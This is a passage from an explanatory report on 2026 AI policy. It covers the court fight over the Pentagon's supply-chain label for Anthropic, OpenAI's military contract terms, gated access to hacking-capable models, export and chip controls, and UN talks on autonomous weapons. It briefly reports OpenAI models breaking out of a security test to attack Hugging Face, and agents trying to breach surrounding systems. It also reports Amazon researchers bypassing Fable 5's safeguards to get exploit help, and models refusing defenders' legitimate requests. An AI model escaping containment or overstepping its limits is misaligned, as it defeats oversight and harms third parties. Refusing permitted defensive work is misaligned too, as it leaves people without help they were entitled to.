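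The Pentagon had also skipped steps that protect suppliers. The law required it to consider less drastic measures, and the record contained no sign that it had. Its own regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. Once a company shows that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, the government must prove that it would have done the same without them. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a danger, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the argument became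 public. Michael also wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The memo also gives the government some support, because it lists the restrictive terms before it mentions the press. A dispute over those terms could easily explain why the Pentagon ended the contract. It is a much weaker explanation for Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. The government conceded that no law allowed that order.

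### The appeals court ruling

The challenge to the second designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed and held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks, whatever the motive. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble.

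The majority thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would break its terms. Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Lin's order. The refusals she describes, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it did not object to the one military operation she discusses.

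Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought section 4713 requires the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252, and would have ruled for Anthropic.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
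| Failure to follow the required procedure | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The majority had a good practical argument. A soldier whose software refuses a task is in the same trouble whether the programmer was a saboteur or a pacifist. But nearly all software has limits that its maker chose. Some drone makers, for example, program their aircraft not to fly near airports. On the majority's reading, that seems to count as manipulation too, and the maker would have to rely on the secretary's judgement that the risk was not serious. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

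The two courts could disagree about motive because they were applying different laws. That does not explain their disagreement about speech, since the same First Amendment applied to both and they considered largely the same events.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). That claim is hard to accept because the ruling could apply to any supplier that restricts how an agency uses its software.

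The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

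For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Contractors can generally still use it elsewhere in their businesses, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, and the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

The designation has hurt Anthropic less than the company feared. In court it had predicted that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but Lin suspended the broadest ones in March. When its shares began trading on 19 November, investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion. A smaller supplier with few other customers might have had to give in.

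The limits have also done little to stop the Pentagon from using AI as it likes, because it can buy from someone else. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's limits would restrict the Pentagon only if the other leading suppliers insisted on similar terms.

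### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
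|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most national security work, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Purchased personal data | Amodei's main example of what the law fails to prevent | No deliberate tracking of Americans with it |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, for now | The model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control |
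| Detecting a violation | Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude | OpenAI runs its own filters, and its cleared staff are involved |

The obvious criticism is that these terms add little to existing law. A promise not to let a model direct weapons where the law requires human control adds no new restriction, and American policy does not ban autonomous weapons outright. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

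OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. This is clearest for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date. The published clause on human control has no date of its own, and a court might read it as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time.

On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added the language on purchased data, which goes beyond existing law if agencies may otherwise buy such data freely. The new terms also excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they sign a new agreement. But the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it is arguable whether it applies to an analyst who buys a large dataset for some other purpose and finds Americans in it.

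Because the Pentagon accepted this language, it is less likely that it objected to every written limit on surveillance. It may have found OpenAI's version easier to accept because the contract begins with "all lawful purposes" and ties the limits to the law. Anthropic, by contrast, openly wanted to forbid some things the law allows.

OpenAI's better argument is that its technical controls may catch violations that Anthropic would have no way to see. The Pentagon reaches OpenAI's models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs and updates the filters that check how people use them. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is less convincing, since a distant computer can choose a target and send its location to a drone over a working data link.

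These arrangements also give OpenAI more power over its military customer than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not change a model after delivering it, whereas OpenAI can update its filters at any time. If training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation under section 4713, filtering requests presumably is too, so the Pentagon could use the same law against OpenAI in a dispute. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but what happened to Anthropic when it insisted on its limits may deter OpenAI from doing so.

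### Limits that Congress could set

A law could address the main complaint on each side. Elected representatives would set the limits, as the Pentagon wants, and those limits could cover the uses of AI that Amodei says existing law does not. A law would also apply to any supplier the Pentagon chose and to software the Pentagon wrote itself.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of records that they otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended.

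OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It has been less clear about which uses it means. A useful law would have to name them and specify whether building files on millions of Americans from purchased records counts as surveillance. Congress would also need a way to check what the Pentagon does with AI on classified networks, where neither the public nor, in Anthropic's case, the supplier can see it.

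## AI models that can attack computer networks: developers choose who gets access

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about two uses of Claude by one customer. When a model can break into computer networks, Anthropic and OpenAI also decide who can be a customer. In 2026 both companies built models they thought too dangerous to sell to everyone without restrictions. They released public versions that refuse most hacking work and reserved the full abilities for organisations they had approved.

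### Why repair and attack begin the same way

Programmers who want to repair a software flaw and attackers who want to exploit it both have to find it first, and usually have to trigger it to prove that it is real. The programmers then rewrite the faulty code, while the attackers work out how to use the flaw to run their own commands, and often have to combine several flaws to get past a system's defences.

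Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, to the model's general skill with code. A model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find the mistakes in it. A developer therefore can't easily remove a model's ability to attack software without also removing its ability to repair it.

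### A simulated attack on a company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three.

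Nobody defended the simulated network, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that these models can take over small, poorly defended networks once they are inside, and many real companies have networks like this. The test did not measure how the models would perform against a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

OpenAI's later tests suggest that AI models can also breach strong defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that when a user opened a web page, an attacker could run commands on their computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety rules.

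### How Anthropic picked its partners

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because it feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Instead, Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing, whose first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised members up to $100 million in free use of the model.

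In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the main criterion as how much harm a successful attack on the organisation's code would cause. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Members must also meet Anthropic's security requirements.

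This is a sensible way to share a scarce tool, since one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs the repair. This approach does less for a town's water company, which runs software that others wrote and may have customised it in ways the maker never sees.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released its next model in two versions. The public could use Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems check each request and block those that look dangerous. The blocked requests include those to build an attack or look for flaws, and some that are probably harmless. Selected partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

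Anthropic has since at least partly replaced invitations with applications. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams can apply through a verification programme. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, so it can see far more of these customers' work than it could of the Pentagon's.

### How OpenAI picked its users

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, opened in May 2026 and admits many more organisations. It has had two tiers since August. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the Blue tier offers GPT-5.6 Sol with looser limits, for work such as finding flaws and analysing malicious software. The Red tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find flaws and test whether an attacker could exploit them.

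Applicants for OpenAI's Daybreak may have to describe their organisation and their planned defensive work, and OpenAI says approval is not automatic. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* adds that they must be willing to provide extended personal information. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use Daybreak, including defence organisations and police. Their work is supposed to be defensive, but a police force that finds a flaw in a phone has a reason to keep it secret so that it can use the flaw to get into phones.

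OpenAI was more selective with Astra. When it announced the release on 1 September, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI would not name the other testers, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well.

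Everyone else would get a version that refuses more. In tests where people tried to get around its limits, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of an attacker's ten attempts independently had the remaining 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. The real figure should be lower, because the attempts would not be independent and OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches accounts for repeated abuse.

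A developer's own models can attack others even when the developer chooses its customers carefully. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to find out. In a later test modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards off tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

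### When Washington overruled a developer

Developers can choose who gets access only as long as their government lets them. On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the US government put the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export control. The models had been out for three days. Anthropic had to keep them from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

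The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and produce a working demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the order withheld nothing that attackers couldn't already get from other models. But Anthropic has a stake in the matter, and officials had to decide quickly about a model that few people outside the company had tested.

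Anthropic trained a new filter. The company says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models so officials can test them before release.

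In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Unlike an ordinary refusal to license a sale, the order took a product away from existing customers, much as SpaceX can cut off Starlink users.

### The people left out

Many defenders complained that the public models would not help them, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face, for example, asked Anthropic's models for help while it was under attack from OpenAI's models, and they refused. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

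OpenAI has written that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It still approves each applicant, but it has tried to let in more of them and has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need such tools, but says it is holding back because safeguards that stop attackers without stopping defenders are hard to build.

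Foreign governments object for a different reason. Two American companies decide whether other countries' hospitals and power grids get help, and Washington can reverse the decision. Glasswing's launch partners were all American. When the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 in late June, a set of American organisations got it back first, and the foreign partners had to wait. The companies have responded by widening access. Anthropic has expanded abroad. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI would let EU cyber teams evaluate GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak to Challenge Anthropic’s Mythos in Cyber Defense*.

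That doesn't address the worry that access could be withdrawn. A government that plans its defences around an American model could suddenly lose it, as Ukraine lost Starlink. An open-weight model is less capable, but nobody can take it away.

### How far open-weight models trail

Developers argue that restricting access gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get equally capable models. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. This head start ends when someone publishes an equally capable model without effective safeguards, so its length depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

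| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, combined from many tests | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months |

The research organisation Epoch AI measures general ability, so its figure may not hold for a model that is unusually good or bad at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only hacking. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on short tasks. On long simulations, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the simulation result because there were few simulations.

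Neither estimate shows how long open-weight models will take to match Mythos Preview, which was a large jump over earlier models. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), partly answered this by testing Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot later published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model took over the simulated company network in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it.

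By that measure, an open-weight model had reproduced Mythos Preview's best-known feat in less than four months. On average, though, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. In a separate test of 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best models did so on about 20. An attacker who can tolerate nine failures may care more about the one success than the average, but Kimi K3 still looks much weaker against a well-protected target.

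### What four or seven months allow

A lead of a few months is much more useful for some software than for others. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw today, and attackers can find it too after four months (17 weeks) or seven months (30 weeks). The software's maker needs time to write a fix, which users then install gradually. The figures are invented, but the contrast between the rows is realistic.

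| System | Repair ready after | Time for half the remaining users to install it | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser that updates itself | 2 weeks | 1 week | Almost none | Almost none |
| Company servers | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 39% | 13% |
| Hospital and factory equipment | 13 weeks | 1 year | 95% | 80% |

Even the shorter lead is long enough for browsers. The extra three months make the most difference for company servers, where they cut the share exposed by about two-thirds. Most of the hospital and factory equipment stays exposed either way, because hospitals and factories can't easily stop their machines for an update, and some makers no longer support old ones. However good the flaw-finding model is, protecting this equipment requires somebody to pay for replacements or keep it off the internet.

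Publishing a fix also helps attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and attack anyone who has not updated. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, whose computers still lacked the fix or ran old versions of Windows. People who are slow to update can therefore be in danger as soon as a fix is published, well before open-weight models catch up.

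Anthropic says that the current bottleneck is checking, reporting and repairing flaws, and that many partners now use Mythos Preview to write repairs. That should shorten the times in the second column of the table. Those in the third column depend on people who may never have heard of Project Glasswing. Partners can also check new programs before release, so that fewer flaws need repair later.

### Chips as a way to lengthen the lead

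GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and most other leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which need large numbers of advanced chips to train them. The supply chain for these chips has several chokepoints. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the best ones, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

The United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. With fewer chips, Chinese developers have to run fewer experiments and train smaller models, so they should take longer to match the leading developers. American officials also wanted to slow China's military, so they would have had reason for the controls even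 if nobody had published a model's weights.

The United States has since loosened the rules. In August 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to meet earlier limits, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. A January 2026 rule let officials approve sales of the H200 case by case. That chip has more than six times the H20's computing performance. The rule limits sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States and requires an independent laboratory to test the chips first. For Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips, the default was still refusal. China has also limited sales by discouraging its companies from buying some Nvidia chips so that they would buy Chinese ones.

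Smugglers get around the rules by buying chips through other countries. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of a scheme to send them on to China, and that the smugglers set up dummy servers to fool inspectors.

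Some evidence suggests that the controls hurt Chinese AI developers. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money. In June 2025 an American official estimated that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

Yet AISI found that the gap in hacking ability shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months while the controls were in force. The gap might have shrunk faster without the controls, so this doesn't show that they failed. Chinese developers had also stocked up on chips before the rules tightened and rented others in data centres abroad. American developers accuse some of them of training on the answers of American models, which takes far less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. The controls have probably lengthened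 the lead somewhat, but nobody has shown by how much.

They also do little once a model is public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. AISI estimated that a full-length run of its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

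## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations: one rule for every holder

Export controls on chips and restricted access to AI models give an ability to some people and keep it from others. Many governments want autonomous weapons governed instead by a rule on what the weapons may do. The rule would apply equally to Russia, the United States and Panama, so nobody would have to decide which countries deserve to have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members.

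In November 2026 a conference in Geneva agreed to spend up to two more years working out such a rule, but it did not agree that the rule would be legally binding.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a description of a target, such as the outline of a tank or the signal of a radar. The person who activates it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Such a weapon doesn't need AI. For decades, warships have carried guns that can automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles.

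Some drones in Ukraine come close to being autonomous weapons. Jamming often cuts the pilot's link as a drone nears its target, so these drones are built to lock on to a vehicle the pilot has picked and finish the attack alone. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon as most governments use the term, because the pilot selected the target, but it becomes one if it loses that vehicle and picks another.

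The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to interpret the law of war, has made the best-known proposal for a treaty. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends two prohibitions:

- **Unpredictable weapons:** nobody could use an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- **Weapons that target people:** nobody could use an autonomous weapon to attack people directly, as opposed to objects.

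The ICRC (2026) would restrict all other autonomous weapons. States would have to limit the types of target, how long and over what area the weapon operates, and the scale of the attack. They could use the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A person would have to supervise it and be able to step in or switch it off in time.

The distinction between people and objects makes sense because a machine can recognise many military objects more easily than it can judge a person's status. A tank is nearly always a lawful target, but soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a weapon that targets soldiers would have to detect this. Oddly, though, the distinction would allow a machine to destroy a tank with three people inside but not to fire at one soldier standing next to it.

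Many supporters of a ban also think it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill someone. Better software could resolve Anthropic's objection, which was that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but it would not resolve the objection in principle.

### What American policy requires

The Pentagon has its own policy, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, which OpenAI's 2026 contract cites, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each strike. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon.

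Under the directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops get them. The directive exempts some defensive systems that an operator supervises, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

Applied to some typical weapons, the two sets of rules would have roughly these results:

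| Weapon | ICRC proposal | US directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles on its own | Legal, within limits | Legal; usually exempt from senior review if an operator supervises it |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a tank its pilot picked | Probably not an autonomous weapon | Legal without senior review |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | Legal only away from civilians, for a limited time and under supervision | Legal after senior review |
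| Drone that searches an area for enemy soldiers | Illegal | Legal after senior review |

The greatest difference is in the last row. Under the American policy, a weapon's approval for a given job depends on whether officials have tested it well enough to trust it, while the ICRC would prohibit one job however well the weapon had been tested.

### The conference in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

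Before the conference, countries had found it easier to agree on what an autonomous weapon is than on what to forbid. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons but left open whether it would become law, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC (2026) thought that an August draft captured much of the experts' discussion, but wanted any binding treaty to add several elements, including a ban on weapons that target people.

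In October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, meaning a treaty or a less formal agreement. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not legally binding.

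Support in that committee has been broad for years but has not grown much. A 2024 resolution passed there by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The 2025 vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). When the full Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China, India, Iran, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine among those that abstained. Several of these countries are among the world's main makers or users of armed drones, so a rule they ignored would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

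The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Diplomats told reporters that Russia also raised procedural objections that forced the chairman to cancel several formal meetings (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)).

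Negotiators reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend what legal force it should have. The instrument could become a binding protocol to the convention or a set of voluntary guidelines.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish one by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn, who heads an international law group, described the result as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

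Nakamitsu has a point, because the parties had until then mainly discussed what an agreement might contain, and the experts now have a mandate to write one. But the states that refused a binding treaty in 2026 can refuse again in 2028, and the mandate gives them no reason to change their minds.

### Why cheating would be hard to detect

Even under a binding treaty, members would need assurance that the others were obeying it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the conflict over monitoring in 1946 is common to arms control in general. Inspectors who see enough to catch a cheating state may also learn things that would help its enemies attack it. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection can reveal cheating and still leave the inspected state safe.

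Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors searched for banned weapons while Saddam Hussein feared an American attack or a coup. American intelligence agencies used the inspections to learn about the security forces that protected him, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those forces' sites. Saddam therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors even where he had no banned weapons to hide, and his obstruction convinced others that he was hiding some. Coe and Vaynman also examine the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

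Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the severity of this conflict depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military form from its civilian one, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look more closely if the two forms look alike, and a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely integrated. Agreement is least likely when both problems occur together.

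A hobby drone that follows a cyclist to film her uses much the same kind of tracking as an autonomous drone that follows a truck to destroy it. The cameras and processors are on general sale, and armies use drones in infantry, artillery and supply units.

The treaty would also have to distinguish between two military drones that look identical but operate in different modes. In one mode, the software finds possible targets and shows them to an operator, who must press a button before the drone attacks. In the other, the drone attacks without waiting. The difference may be one setting, which a technician could change in a minute or send to thousands of drones as an update.

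Inspectors could check even a large fleet of drones by sampling. If 1 percent of an army's drones were in the forbidden mode, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. But the army could switch every drone to the permitted mode before an inspection and back afterward.

The inspectors would therefore have to read the software to see whether it contained a forbidden mode. In doing so they would learn which features the drone uses to identify a target, when it abandons an attack and how it responds to jamming. An enemy who learned this could design decoys and camouflage to fool the drone. The state could offer to show only a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could use it to check that the software hadn't changed since their last visit, but they couldn't tell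 from it what the software does, and the army could still load a different program in wartime.

Some of the ICRC's limits would be easier to check because they affect a weapon's hardware. A drone with no radio or cable link cannot receive an order to stop, so it fails the requirement for supervision. A small battery limits how long a drone can search for targets. Hardware checks could reveal the weapons with the least human control, though they cannot show whether anyone will use a link that is present.

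Wreckage is another source of evidence, and collecting it doesn't require the owner's consent. Armies routinely take apart drones that crash on their side of the front. They may be able to recover the software and learn whether the drone could attack without an order. The owner could encrypt the software or make it erase itself, and could claim that the enemy had faked the evidence. Still, examining wreckage avoids part of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an enemy will do it whether or not there is a treaty.

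### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a new treaty point out that the law of war already covers every weapon. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market breaks these rules today.

The ICRC replies that existing law "does not provide all the answers" and that specific rules would help developers avoid costly redesigns. The general rules do not specify how long a machine may search for targets or whether somebody must be able to recall it. Each government decides these matters for itself, and an army under pressure is likely to choose what is convenient. It is also unclear who is responsible if an autonomous weapon kills civilians. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries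 resist* lists as candidates the officer who authorised its use, the soldier who configured it and possibly the company that wrote the software. A treaty could settle this by requiring a named commander to answer for each use.

A protocol to the convention would do little to protect people from their own government. The convention applies to wars, including civil wars, but not to riots and similar disturbances. A president who sent armed robots against demonstrators would violate human rights law, but his own courts might be unable to enforce it.

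### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Supporters of autonomous weapons say the weapons could respond faster than people, make fewer errors and keep soldiers out of danger. A frightened soldier may shoot at a movement behind a door, but a machine feels no fear, so its owner could program it to hold fire until the target was clearer, even at the risk of losing the machine.

If such weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, the ICRC's ban on targeting people would lead to more civilian deaths, and its supporters would have to defend it on principle alone. Armies have published little that would allow a fair comparison. A test range is a poor substitute for a town where some fighters wear civilian clothes and the enemy is trying to deceive the machine. An army could also program its weapons to fire on very little evidence. Even if each attack killed fewer people, there might be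 more attacks, since a government that risks none of its own soldiers may find it easier to go to war.

The argument for autonomy is strongest in defence against missiles and drones, where a person may react too slowly and the target is an object. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would allow such defences. But the ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to places where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Read literally, that would forbid automatic interceptors over a city under attack, such as Kyiv, where they might save the most civilians. A sensible treaty would need an exception for intercepting weapons already in flight, with precautions against falling debris and against mistaking an airliner for a missile.

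### What if rivals ignore the rule?

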